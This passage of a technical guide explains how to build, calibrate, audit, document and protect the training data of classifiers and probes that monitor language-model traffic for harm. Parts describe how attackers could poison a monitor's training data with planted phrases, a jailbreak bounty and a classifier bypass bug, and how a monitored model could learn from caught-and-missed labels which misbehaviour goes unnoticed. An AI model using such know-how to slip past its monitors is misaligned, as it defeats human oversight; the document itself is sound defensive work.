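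A limit makes more sense when people review every alarm. If reviewers can handle about 600 alarms a day, the middle threshold in the example is unusable, however low its weighted error. But a limit doesn't make a monitor good at finding harm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested several methods of controlling false alarms on two datasets of harmful conversations. All of them controlled false alarms, but recall varied greatly depending on whether the underlying classifier's training suited the task.

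### From calibration data to live traffic

A threshold that gives the right false positive rate on one kind of harmless exchange may give a very different rate on another. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) shows how this can make a monitor look better than it is. The researchers set thresholds on plainly worded harmless prompts so that each monitor flagged the same share as the language model refused, typically 1%. On reworded prompts, one probe flagged 72% to 79% of the harmful requests that the model had answered. But rewording can also make harmless prompts look suspicious. When the researchers instead matched false positive rates on reworded prompts, monitors did no better than the model's own refusals.

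Each set of disguised harmful examples needs a matching set of harmless examples with the same disguises. A monitor that flags at random has a miss rate and a false positive rate that add up to 100%, so a monitor that misses 30% of disguised harmful prompts and flags 70% of disguised harmless ones does no better than chance on that kind of prompt.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their earlier systems so that the classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In the two-stage system, this rate applied to the second classifier on its own. The first had a much lower threshold and passed about 10% of traffic to the second. The final system used a probe as its first stage, and the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues then measured how much production traffic each system flagged.

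| System | Share of production traffic flagged | Flags a day in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Older system with separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 730 |
| Single classifier reading whole exchanges | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 360 |
| Final system with a probe | 0.050% | 500 |

The older system and the single classifier were calibrated to the same flag rate on WildChat, but the older one flagged nearly twice as much production traffic. The public dataset was good enough to keep the rates low but not to predict them precisely. The developer can correct this in shadow deployment by adjusting the threshold until the flag rate on live traffic is acceptable. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Shadow deployment doesn't measure recall or show how users will respond once the monitor starts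 blocking them.

The final system's 0.05% and the 0.38% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* measure different things, although Cunningham and colleagues compare them, which would be a nearly eightfold reduction. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, so it leaves out flagged conversations that the model would have refused anyway. It is also a share of conversations, 19 in a sample of 5,000, while the 0.05% is a share of individual queries. The earlier classifiers covered only chemical weapons and guarded a different model.

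The older system's 0.073% is a closer comparison, because Cunningham and colleagues measured it on production traffic themselves. The final system's flag rate is about a third lower. The comparison is still inexact, because the older system guarded a different model and the measurements come from different periods.

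## Building the training set step by step

Suppose the service with a million exchanges a day has run for some months with only a prompted monitor, and its operator now wants to train a classifier to replace the monitor. The monitor and a team that investigates suspicious accounts have together found 1,200 harmful exchanges. The figures for this service are illustrative.

### Describing the traffic and reserving test data

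The developer starts by writing down what the monitor will receive. Here, 90% of exchanges come from a chat product and 10% from a coding agent. About 30% are not in English, and 5% are longer than 10,000 tokens. As before, 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges a day concern cyberattacks and 10 concern biological weapons.

The developer also writes the labelling rules, including examples of harmless requests that look harmful. While building OpenAI's moderation system, Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions forced labellers to rely on their own judgement and produced inconsistent data (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*). They held regular sessions on ambiguous cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. Dividing each category by severity also reduced disagreement, for example by separating calls for violence against a group from insulting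 stereotypes about it.

Next, the developer reserves the development and test data before anyone uses the real exchanges as models for writing new ones. Each set contains 400 of the real harmful exchanges, 600 constructed ones written by people who write nothing for the training set, and 50,000 recent exchanges drawn at random. That leaves only 400 real harmful exchanges for training. The developer can add constructed examples to the training set, but needs real ones to measure how well the monitor detects real harm.

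### Filling the composition table

For each source, the developer notes whether the contracts allow training on it, which version of the rules its labels follow, and what it is likely to lack. Investigations, for instance, contain little from accounts that nobody suspected. The developer then decides how many examples to take from each source. The last three columns count harmful and harmless examples together.

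| Source | Harmful | Harmless | Over 10,000 tokens | Not in English | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 0 | 55,000 | 2,750 | 16,500 | 5,500 |
| Investigations and old alarms | 400 | 2,000 | 150 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Written by experts | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Generated from the rules | 13,000 | 13,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 10,400 |
| Red-team conversations | 3,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
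| Requests placed in long documents | 1,600 | 5,000 | 6,600 | 1,800 | 3,500 |
| Total | 20,000 | 80,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 |

Every source except random traffic supplies both labels, so that the monitor can't learn much by recognising the source. The developer should also count the examples in each column separately for harmful and harmless labels. In this set, 2,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless examples are long, which is 10% of each class. If all the long examples were harmless, the totals in the table could be the same, but the monitor would learn that long exchanges are safe.

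The set differs from traffic in several ways, and the developer should be able to give a reason for each:

| | Traffic | Training set | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.01% | 20% | Matching traffic would leave 10 harmful examples in 100,000 |
| Biological weapons, as a share of harm | 10% | 25% | Extra examples help more on the rarer kind |
| Harmless but close to harm, as a share of harmless | about 1% | about 17% | Ordinary chat teaches little about the boundary |
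| Coding agent | 10% | 25% | Half of the known harmful exchanges came from it |
| Over 10,000 tokens | 5% | 10% | Short requests are easy to miss in long documents |
| Written or staged for training | almost none | about 43% | Only 400 real harmful exchanges are available |
| Not in English | 30% | 30% | No difference |

The developer can correct for the first difference by dividing the monitor's estimated odds of harm by about 2,500. The difference in who wrote the examples is the most worrying, because the developer didn't choose it and has no formula to correct for it.

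Two or three large languages could still make up almost all of the 30% for other languages. Markov and colleagues handled a similar problem by sampling from each group of production data in proportion to the square root of the group's size. Under that rule, a language with 100 times as much traffic as another would get only ten times as many examples.

### Comparison with a published training set

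For comparison, *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) lists the sources of its 78,358 training examples. Dobrovolskyi fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, to sort documents into six kinds of sensitive or malicious material and one safe category. GPT-4 wrote about 58.6% of the examples, 50.7% as general synthetic data and 7.8% as what he calls hard negatives. The rest come from public sources such as a database of software vulnerabilities and a collection of corporate emails.

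In the illustrative set, a language model generates 26% of the examples, and 57% are real exchanges from the service. Dobrovolskyi had no equivalent real data, because his classifier reads documents on the customer's own computer and sends nothing back.

His hard negatives also differ from those in the table above. Of the 6,400 he first generated, 3,000 were dangerous documents that looked safe, 2,500 were safe documents that looked dangerous, and 900 were borderline. Only the 2,500 safe documents are hard negatives in the sense of harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. If later rebalancing kept the proportions, safe documents of this kind make up about 3% of the final set.

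Limiting the number of examples per subcategory is a simple way to stop one large source from dominating the training set. Dobrovolskyi's raw collection had 116,956 examples, of which 50,000 were vulnerability descriptions. He limited each of 51 subcategories to 5,000 examples and generated more for the small ones, although his breakdown still lists 8,475 vulnerability descriptions under a single subcategory.

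The finished classifier correctly sorted between 84% and 100% of held-out documents from five kinds of source used in training. On medical transcriptions, a source left out of training, it got 82% right, while the original Qwen model got all of them right. The fine-tuned classifier labeled all 18 misclassified transcriptions as personal information instead of medical information. A monitor that only raises an alarm would still have flagged them, but the result shows that fine-tuning can make a model worse on sources missing from the training set.

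The classifier also flagged 2% of the safe documents in his main test, far fewer than the commercial models he compared it with. At that rate, the monitor in the running example would raise about 20,000 false alarms a day. The test documents were synthetic and included deliberately difficult cases, so the rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower.

### How OpenAI collected its data in 2022

Markov and colleagues had the same shortage of harmful examples. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. They had GPT-3 write examples from templates that varied the narrator, the type of text and the writing level, and required each example to include a randomly chosen word. They used these examples to train the first version of the model and to teach the labellers.

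They then chose production exchanges to label, some at random and some for their high scores, as described earlier. They also included the exchanges with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

To test this method, they started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 exchanges from 500,000. About 40% of the chosen exchanges had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of those picked at random. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the chosen exchanges and 0.03% of the random ones, or about 13 in every 2,000 compared with fewer than one.

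Another experiment compared training sets of increasing size. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve on production data. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on the base rate. A perfect score is 1.

| | 90,000 public examples | With 69,000 synthetic added | With 60,000 from production also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
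| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Production data brought the largest improvement in all four categories, although it was the smallest of the three additions. The experiment always added it last, so the results don't show how well it would have worked alone.

Before labelled production data is available, unlabelled traffic can help. Markov and colleagues trained the model to classify public examples while making its internal representations of public and production text hard to tell apart. With only public labels, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the training set included labelled production data, the gain was only 0.011, and the score for hateful content fell slightly.

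OpenAI also tried adding twice as much synthetic data as it had labelled data, taking each label from the prompt or examples used to generate the text. This made the model worse, whereas more synthetic data improved the classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*. One likely reason is that OpenAI already had many good labels from production, so adding noisy ones could only lower the overall quality, while Anthropic used no production data for training. Language models had also become much better at following such prompts by 2025.

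To check their labellers, Markov and colleagues audited two samples for each category: ten examples labelled undesired, to find false alarms, and ten that the model scored above 50%, to find harm the labellers may have missed. They didn't use the simple rate of agreement because labellers who called everything harmless would agree with the auditors nearly all the time.

They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. Auditors then checked a random sample of the examples where model and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the labels they checked were wrong, the labellers went through all the disagreements again. Dobrovolskyi's experience suggests such checks are worthwhile. In a sample of 200 test documents, his classifier disagreed with 25 labels, and two reviewers found that 15 of those labels were wrong.

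### Data collection in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic began by writing rules and generating examples of both classes, as described earlier. In preliminary experiments, its researchers also reduced false alarms by finding harmless subjects that one version of the classifier flagged too often, adding those subjects to the rules, and retraining the classifier.

Kramár and colleagues relied more on people and real traffic. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks and short hard negatives, and ordinary users supplied much of the other harmless data. A language model rewrote some attacks as stories, and another model checked that Gemini's response to them was still harmful, because rewriting can make a harmful request harmless. A developer should run the same check on generated training examples.

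Cunningham and colleagues still trained on synthetic data in 2026, but they suggest that data closer to production traffic could give better classifiers. OpenAI's results from 2022 support this, though for different kinds of harm and much older models. The training set in the composition table therefore uses real traffic wherever there is enough of it and synthetic examples mainly for harm.

### Checking for shortcuts

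Before training the monitor, the developer can train a simple classifier on superficial features alone, such as length, language, number of turns and punctuation. If this classifier predicts the label well, the table needs changing. A classifier that predicts the source of each example is a useful second check.

A third check needs a trained monitor. Markov and colleagues took examples that their model scored as harmful and removed words or parts of words until the score fell below 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16, leaving the text that mattered most to the prediction. They estimated that about 97% of what remained was unsafe. The rest included full stops and some long passages that suggested the model had memorised training examples.

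Testers found other shortcuts by hand. For example, the model gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many hateful examples came from collections of short tweets. It also flagged the phrase "all immigrants" with no other text. Of the 21 training examples with that phrase, 17 were hateful.

The remedy is to add examples that contain the same feature but have the other label. Markov and colleagues filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object, such as a blanket, so that the model had to use the subject and the insult together. In the running example, the developer might find that the word "exploit" raises every score, and then add harmless questions about exploiting a gap in the market or patching a known exploit.

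### Training and removing sources

The choice of starting model can matter as much as another batch of data. Anthropic's classifiers worked better when trained from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with only pretraining than from one already trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers think the refusal-trained version had learned a broader idea of harm that conflicted with their rules.

More data doesn't always help either. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their exchanges because using more didn't improve it. The developer in the running example could compare training on 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 examples, keeping the mix the same. If the last two give equal results, more of the same mix won't help, and the developer should add new kinds of example instead.

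To find out what each source contributes, the developer removes one source at a time, retrains, and compares recall at the same false positive rate. With six sources and three random starting points per version, this takes 21 training runs, including three on the full set. Removing a source also makes the set smaller and changes the share of harmful examples. The developer should therefore adjust the class weights to keep the effective share constant, and also try removing as many harmful and harmless examples at random as the source contained.

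Testing two monitors on the same cases can show that a small difference between them is real. Suppose the full monitor and one trained without the red-team conversations disagree on 40 of 1,000 harmful examples. The full monitor is right on 28 of these and the other on 12, so the full monitor's recall is 1.6 percentage points higher. If neither monitor were better, the difference in correct answers would have a standard deviation of about √40, or 6.3. The observed difference is 16, which would be unusual by chance.

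Two sources with similar examples can each look useless when removed alone, so the developer should test removing both before discarding either. The developer should also break down the results by category, since the long documents may not improve average recall but still account for most of the recall on long inputs.

### Threshold, shadow deployment and launch

The developer sets the threshold on the development set, then evaluates the monitor on the test set once. Suppose the monitor has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, as in the earlier examples.

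During shadow deployment, the developer compares the flag rate across products, languages and lengths. If one language has 1% of the traffic and 20% of the flags, reviewers should read the flagged text before the monitor blocks anyone. They should also check any language with almost no flags, because the monitor may not work well in that language.

At launch, the monitor should act on only a small share of traffic, and testers should attack the complete system. In Anthropic's test with outside red-teamers, one participant appeared to have found an attack that worked on every question. The cause was a software error that better training data would not have fixed. It let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

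### Auditing unflagged traffic

Once in service, the monitor misses about 10 harmful exchanges a day among the 998,910 it doesn't flag. If reviewers read 2,000 of these at random each day, they find on average

2,000 × 10 / 998,910 ≈ 0.02

harmful exchanges a day, or one every 50 days. At a minute per exchange, each one costs about 1,670 hours of work.

Reviewers can do far better by dividing the unflagged exchanges into groups. If group h contains N_h exchanges, of which m_h are harmful, then reviewing n_h of them at random finds n_h m_h / N_h on average. The yield of each review is therefore the share of the group that is harmful. A monitor that ranks exchanges reasonably well will have its densest misses just below the threshold, as in this example:

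| Unflagged exchanges | Number a day | Harmful | Reviewed a day | Found a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores below the threshold | 10,000 | 6 | 1,200 | 0.72 |
| New kinds of input | 20,000 | 2 | 600 | 0.06 |
| Everything else | 968,910 | 2 | 200 | 0.0004 |

The same 2,000 reviews now find about 39 harmful exchanges in 50 days instead of one. Using all of them on the highest-scoring exchanges would find 60, but these would all be cases that the monitor nearly caught. Reviewers would never see the other four of each day's ten misses, even though the next monitor has more to learn from them.

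New kinds of input get extra reviews because the monitor's scores are least reliable on them. These inputs include exchanges from recently launched features and any that a classifier can easily distinguish from the training set. The developer doesn't know in advance how much harm they contain, so the 600 reviews are partly for estimating that.

The 200 random reviews are meant to detect a large failure. With them alone, the developer would take more than six years to find one harmful exchange in the last group. But if the developer finds none in 50 days, they can be 95% confident that the group contains fewer than about 290 harmful exchanges a day on average. Random reviews also give every exchange some chance of being selected, which importance weights require.

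A developer who mainly wanted to estimate the number of misses would divide the reviews differently. For a fixed total number of reviews, the variance of the estimate is smallest when n_h is proportional to N_h √(d_h(1 − d_h)), where d_h is the harmful share of group h. In this example, about three quarters of the reviews would go to the last group. Even then, one day's estimate would have a standard error of 41 misses when the true number is 10, and reducing the error to about two would take a year of audits. It therefore makes more sense to use most of the audit to find new examples.

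### Refreshing the training set

After 30 days, reviewers have about 2,700 harmful exchanges that the monitor caught and about 23 that it missed. If the developer adds them all, harm that the monitor already catches will make up even more of the next training set. It would be better to keep every missed case and a few hundred of the caught ones, chosen to cover different kinds of harm. Some of each should go into new test sets.

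The number of alarms can show when something has changed. If 1,090 alarms are expected in a day, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 33, so 1,200 on a comparable day would be a good reason to look for a cause. But a fall in recall from 90% to 80% would mean only ten fewer alarms a day, which is less than the usual variation. Over a month, the fall in confirmed cases would stand out from chance, but it could equally mean that fewer people were attempting harm, so the developer also needs fresh attacks from red-teamers.

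A reasonable schedule for this service would be:

| When | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Every day | Reviews the alarms and 2,000 unflagged exchanges |
| Every month | Tests the monitor on new attacks and recent traffic |
| Every three months | Retrains, and repeats the shortcut checks and source removals |
| When a rule changes | Relabels the affected examples and retrains |
| Before a new product or language launches | Adds test cases and training examples for it |
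| Before the monitored model changes | Retests the monitor, and refits it if it is a probe |

How often the developer retrains the monitor should depend on how quickly it gets worse. If a three-month-old monitor does as well on new attacks as a freshly trained one, the developer can retrain less often. Each new version should run in shadow mode beside the current one and replace it only if it does better on recent cases without losing recall on old ones.

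### Protecting the data

An attacker who knows that unflagged traffic is labeled harmless and used for training can try to plant examples in it. Suppose the 55,000 random exchanges are drawn from a month's traffic of 30 million. Someone who sends 10,000 disguised requests containing an unusual phrase can expect about 18 of them to enter the training set labeled "harmless". That may be enough to have an effect, since the mistake with "all immigrants" apparently came from only 21 examples.

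If the developer takes at most one exchange from each account, the attacker would have to open thousands of accounts. The developer can also search new data for groups of nearly identical messages, and use a fixed test set to compare monitors trained with and without the latest batch. If adding a phrase to known harmful examples sharply lowers their scores, that is a sign of tampering. User reports and appeals need the same checks, because they let outsiders influence labels directly.

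The harmful examples can themselves be dangerous. To train a monitor for biological weapons, a developer may have a model without safeguards write detailed answers, and 5,000 of these would be valuable to the people the monitor is meant to stop. The developer should give access only to staff who need the answers, and log every access. Many tasks don't require the real material. Anthropic gave its outside red-teamers questions whose answers would not be hazardous, and it left some details of its method out of *Constitutional Classifiers* to protect the system it describes.

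Real exchanges also contain personal data. OpenAI masked it before scoring production data in 2022, and Kramár and colleagues removed it from the traffic they used. But removing personal data can create a shortcut. If real harmless messages contain the placeholder "[NAME]" and generated harmful ones contain invented names, the monitor can learn to treat the placeholder as a sign that a message is harmless. The developer should treat every source the same way, preferably by replacing real details with realistic invented ones. Realistic replacements matter most for a monitor that detects leaks of personal data, because masking would remove the data it needs to detect.

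Finally, the monitor's data should stay out of the monitored model's training. A model trained on the test cases may refuse them or behave unusually well on them, so the results no longer show how it would behave in deployment. If the monitor is meant to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, examples labelled "caught" and "missed" could also teach the model which behaviour goes unnoticed. Developers who want to train the model to refuse harmful requests can write a separate dataset for that.

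The developer can keep the data apart by storing it separately and putting a unique string of characters in every file, so that anyone preparing training data for the model can search for the string and remove the files. Publishing the data makes it much harder to control. Dobrovolskyi released his training data and main test set, so others can check his results, but future models can also train on the data. A developer can publish a sample and the composition table while keeping the test set private.

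## Documenting the training data

The people who retrain a monitor in two years may not have built its first training set. They need a record that lets them predict where the monitor will fail, rebuild the training set, and tell whether new traffic or new rules have made it out of date.

Total example counts are often too coarse to predict failures. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open monitor that Astroware AI trained to screen prompts in 46 languages. For an early version, the developers translated only the harmful examples. The monitor learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Counting harmful and harmless examples separately for each language would have revealed the problem.

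A reader needs the exact inputs and steps to rebuild a training set. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues store the source, language and licence type with every example, and their scripts can regenerate the corpus from public datasets without redistributing any text. An operator that trains on private traffic may have to delete some of it later, so it should keep a frozen copy for as long as its privacy rules allow and log what it deletes.

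To judge whether the set is out of date, a reader needs a description of the original traffic and test results for each part of it. Suppose the monitor in the running example flags 0.08% of harmless chat exchanges and 0.28% of harmless coding-agent exchanges. With 10% of traffic coming from the coding agent, the overall false positive rate is

0.9 × 0.08% + 0.1 × 0.28% = 0.1%

If the agent's share grows to 30% and the two rates stay the same, the overall rate rises to 0.14%. The reader can predict, without running a new test, about 1,400 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

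### Datasheets for Datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, first circulated in March 2018 and usually cited in its 2021 version) introduced the best-known format for such a record. The idea comes from electronics, where every component comes with a description of its characteristics and test results. The 2021 version has more than fifty questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Gebru and colleagues want the creators to answer by hand, because doing so may lead them to reconsider their choices while they can still change them.

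Some datasheet questions concern mismatch. Creators have to say whether the dataset is a representative sample of a larger set, explain why if it isn't, and give any sampling probabilities. But the larger set is the source of the examples, which may not be deployment traffic. In the running example, the 55,000 random exchanges are a representative sample of traffic, but the 26,000 generated examples weren't drawn from any larger set. A developer could answer the questions correctly for every source and still not explain how the combined set differs from what the monitor will score. Gebru and colleagues also don't intend datasheets for tracking versions or provenance.

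### Croissant

Croissant is a machine-readable format for dataset metadata. MLCommons, an industry consortium, published version 1.1 on 29 January 2026. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) requires each Croissant file to give the dataset's name, description, licence, creator, publication date and web address, and to list its data files. It can also include a version number, the training and test splits, and a checksum for each data file, which reveals any later change. Creators can attach provenance to a single value, such as the person or program that assigned a label.

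A separate vocabulary, MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), adds 20 properties for responsible AI, including known biases, limitations and labelling software. Nineteen take free text. No property is specifically for the intended traffic, each source's sampling probability or the version of the labelling rules. A developer could describe these under "limitations", but software couldn't easily compare them with live traffic. Adding structured fields, which Croissant allows, would be better.

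A monitor's developer should freeze the training set and assign a new version number for every training run, because adding recent data can change how the monitor behaves. This differs from MLCommons' guidance for Croissant, which recommends keeping the same number when an update to a continuously growing dataset only adds recent data.

### Fields for a deliberate mismatch

The record should first describe the traffic the monitor is intended for, because departures in the training data are defined relative to it. It should then give the sampling probability for each source. If the developer drew the 55,000 random exchanges from a month's traffic of 30 million, each exchange had about a 1 in 545 chance of selection. A later developer can use these probabilities to calculate importance weights.

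Each departure from the test data needs a documented reason and correction. Without the correction for the larger share of harmful examples, a reader might take a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm, when the real figure is about 0.4%. Readers can also use the reason to judge when a departure is no longer necessary. If investigators find 5,000 real harmful exchanges, the developer can reconsider using generated ones.

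The record should give the version of the labeling rules, the people or model that applied them, and the checks that each group of examples went through. HaloGuard's developers used a language model to check that translated harmful prompts kept their original intent. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that the other checks and manual review found accurate. The developers therefore turned off this check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Anyone who relies on the monitor in those languages should know that the harmful examples went through fewer checks.

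The documentation for each generated example should include the generator's name and version, the prompt template and the settings. If a template later turns out to be faulty, the developer can find and replace every example that came from it.

The remaining fields are known gaps and test results. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, provides authors with the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, which already has a field for the conditions under which a dataset is likely to fail. Each test result should link to the model version, threshold and test set behind it. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives its larger model's false positive rate as 3.5% in the abstract and 4.7% in a results table. Linking each figure to its test run would let readers find out why they differ.

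### A record for the running example

This record covers the training set from the composition table. The dates, labelling details and results are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0.0, frozen on 1 September 2026; 100,000 examples; a checksum for every file |
| Intended traffic | August 2026: 1,000,000 exchanges a day, about 0.01% harmful; 90% chat, 10% coding agent; 30% not in English; 5% over 10,000 tokens |
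| Sampling | Random traffic: 1 in 545. Real harmful exchanges: 400 of the 1,200 known, the rest reserved for development and testing. Written and generated examples: no sampling probability |
| Departure: 20% harmful | Reason: too few harmful examples otherwise. Correction: divide the odds by about 2,500 |
| Departure: 25% of harm concerns biological weapons, against 10% in traffic | Reason: extra examples help more on the rarer kind. Correction: report recall separately for each kind |
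| Departure: 43% written or staged | Reason: only 400 real harmful exchanges available. Correction: none known; compare recall on real and constructed cases |
| Rules | Version 3; reviewers relabelled 2,300 examples from version 2 |
| Labels | Real and expert-written harmful examples: two reviewers each. Generated examples: judge model J, prompt 6; people checked 1,000 and changed 30 labels |
| Generation | Model G, version 2; templates 1–40; settings, random seeds and refusal filter stored with each batch |
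| Known gaps | Harm from accounts that nobody suspected; attacks spread over several sessions; harmful requests in less common languages |
| Results on test set 1 | Caught 360 of 400 real harmful exchanges and 570 of 600 constructed ones; flagged 36 of 45,000 harmless chat exchanges and 14 of 5,000 from the coding agent |
| Review the set if | The rules or monitored model change, the coding agent exceeds 20% of traffic, or alarms exceed 1,200 a day |

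The record should include the full composition table, with separate counts for each label. Someone should be responsible for the known gaps and the conditions for review, because the record can go out of date too.

### HaloGuard's construction labels

HaloGuard divides its written rules into 2,940 subcategories. Its developers used these to generate examples, match harmful prompts with harmless ones, and trace failures to particular parts of the data. The finished monitor returns only a verdict, a broad policy category and a confidence score, sometimes with additional categories, but the developers can use the subcategories to investigate errors in much more detail.

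The developers labelled examples by source, generation method and language, and gave matched pairs a shared identifier. However, the exported dataset omits the tags that show which examples were disguised or reformatted, so the developers had to count these in the larger pool of source data. Someone with only the exported dataset would find it hard to check whether, say, most prompts in code blocks are harmful.

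The published composition figures do let readers check one of the developers' explanations. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged about two thirds of harmless prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. The developers blame this partly on these languages having the smallest shares of harmful training examples, but their own figures contradict that:

| Language group | Harmful share of training examples | Harmless test prompts flagged |
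|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% |

Neither the harmful share nor the choice of translation model explains the difference in false alarms by itself. Three groups had smaller harmful shares and far fewer false alarms, and a smaller harmful share would normally make a monitor flag less, not more. One model translated the Indic and East Asian examples, and another translated the Southeast Asian and European ones. Translation quality could still vary by language, and the developers mention that translation models refused some harmful prompts.

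The developers also reviewed 1,420 errors on English benchmarks and decided that the benchmark's label was wrong under HaloGuard's rules in 51.5% of cases. For example, one benchmark counted "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting these labels cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Test sets, like training sets, therefore need a record of which version of the rules their labels follow. But the developers reviewed only cases where the monitor and the benchmark disagreed, so their corrections could only improve the monitor's score.

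### Legal duties and standards

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers how providers of high-risk AI systems collect, label and clean their training, validation and test data. Providers must check the data for bias and gaps, and the data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation, including datasheets on the training data's origin, selection and labelling. MLCommons lists compliance with such rules among the uses of its responsible-AI vocabulary.

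These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

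A monitor that looks for misuse of a general chatbot is probably not high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list that use. The same software could become high-risk if an employer used it to evaluate workers' behaviour or a university used it to detect cheating in exams, since Annex III lists both uses. A monitor built into a high-risk system may also have to appear in that system's documentation.

Article 10 doesn't obviously rule out a deliberate mismatch between training and test data. Its standard for data depends on the system's purpose, and providers can meet it with a combination of datasets. A provider whose training set contains 20% harmful examples could point to a test set of random traffic and to the recorded reason for the difference, though a regulator might not accept this.

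The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for managing AI systems, both cover documentation but leave the format of a dataset record largely to the organisation. The framework is voluntary, and so is the standard unless a customer's contract requires it.

### Getting people to complete the record

Full datasheets take time to write. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides them for three widely used datasets, but concludes that the approach wouldn't scale with limited resources and uses shorter briefs for the rest. When Gebru and colleagues tried their datasheet questions on product teams at two technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions that were grouped in one section. Gebru and colleagues responded by spreading these questions through the form and asking for facts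 instead of legal judgements.

Documentation is easier to enforce when it is compulsory. NeurIPS made Croissant metadata mandatory for dataset papers in 2025, which let the organisers automate some checks. For 2026, the chairs of its Evaluations and Datasets Track warned that reviewers would see a flag on any dataset without responsible-AI metadata (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). A company can similarly refuse to register a training set without a datasheet, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends.

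MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, but this count is weak evidence that people complete the harder fields, because repositories can generate much of the metadata automatically. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool that generates the metadata for datasets too sensitive to upload, which would include most monitors' training data. The tool includes responsible-AI fields only if the user supplies them. Developers can likewise automate counts and checksums, but they have to write the reasons and known gaps themselves.

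Completed records may still go unread. The developer can test whether a record is useful by giving it to a colleague who didn't build the training set, asking them to predict which kinds of traffic will have the highest error rates, and comparing the predictions with the test results.

### What to withhold

A monitor's documentation can help attackers. They can learn what to try from the list of known gaps, and which disguises to avoid from the list of those in the training data. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few security questions to datasheets, and the answers could be equally sensitive.

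Anthropic left some details out of *Constitutional Classifiers* for security reasons, but published the classifiers' written rules in full. It also invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on nearly all of the forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. Outsiders can therefore test a monitor's resistance to attack without seeing its training record.

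But attack tests don't replace the record, because they reveal little about ordinary users. People looking for jailbreaks would have no reason to notice that a monitor flags most harmless prompts in Indic languages. They also couldn't discover that the developer had skipped a check on some labels. Secrecy also gives limited protection, since persistent attackers can find many gaps by trial and error.

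It makes sense for the developer to publish the rules, sources, broad composition and error rates for each language and product, because these help users and researchers more than attackers. The developer can show outside evaluators the exact gaps, generation prompts and samples of harmful data under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer also publishes a checksum of the full record at launch, those evaluators can confirm that nobody has changed it since.
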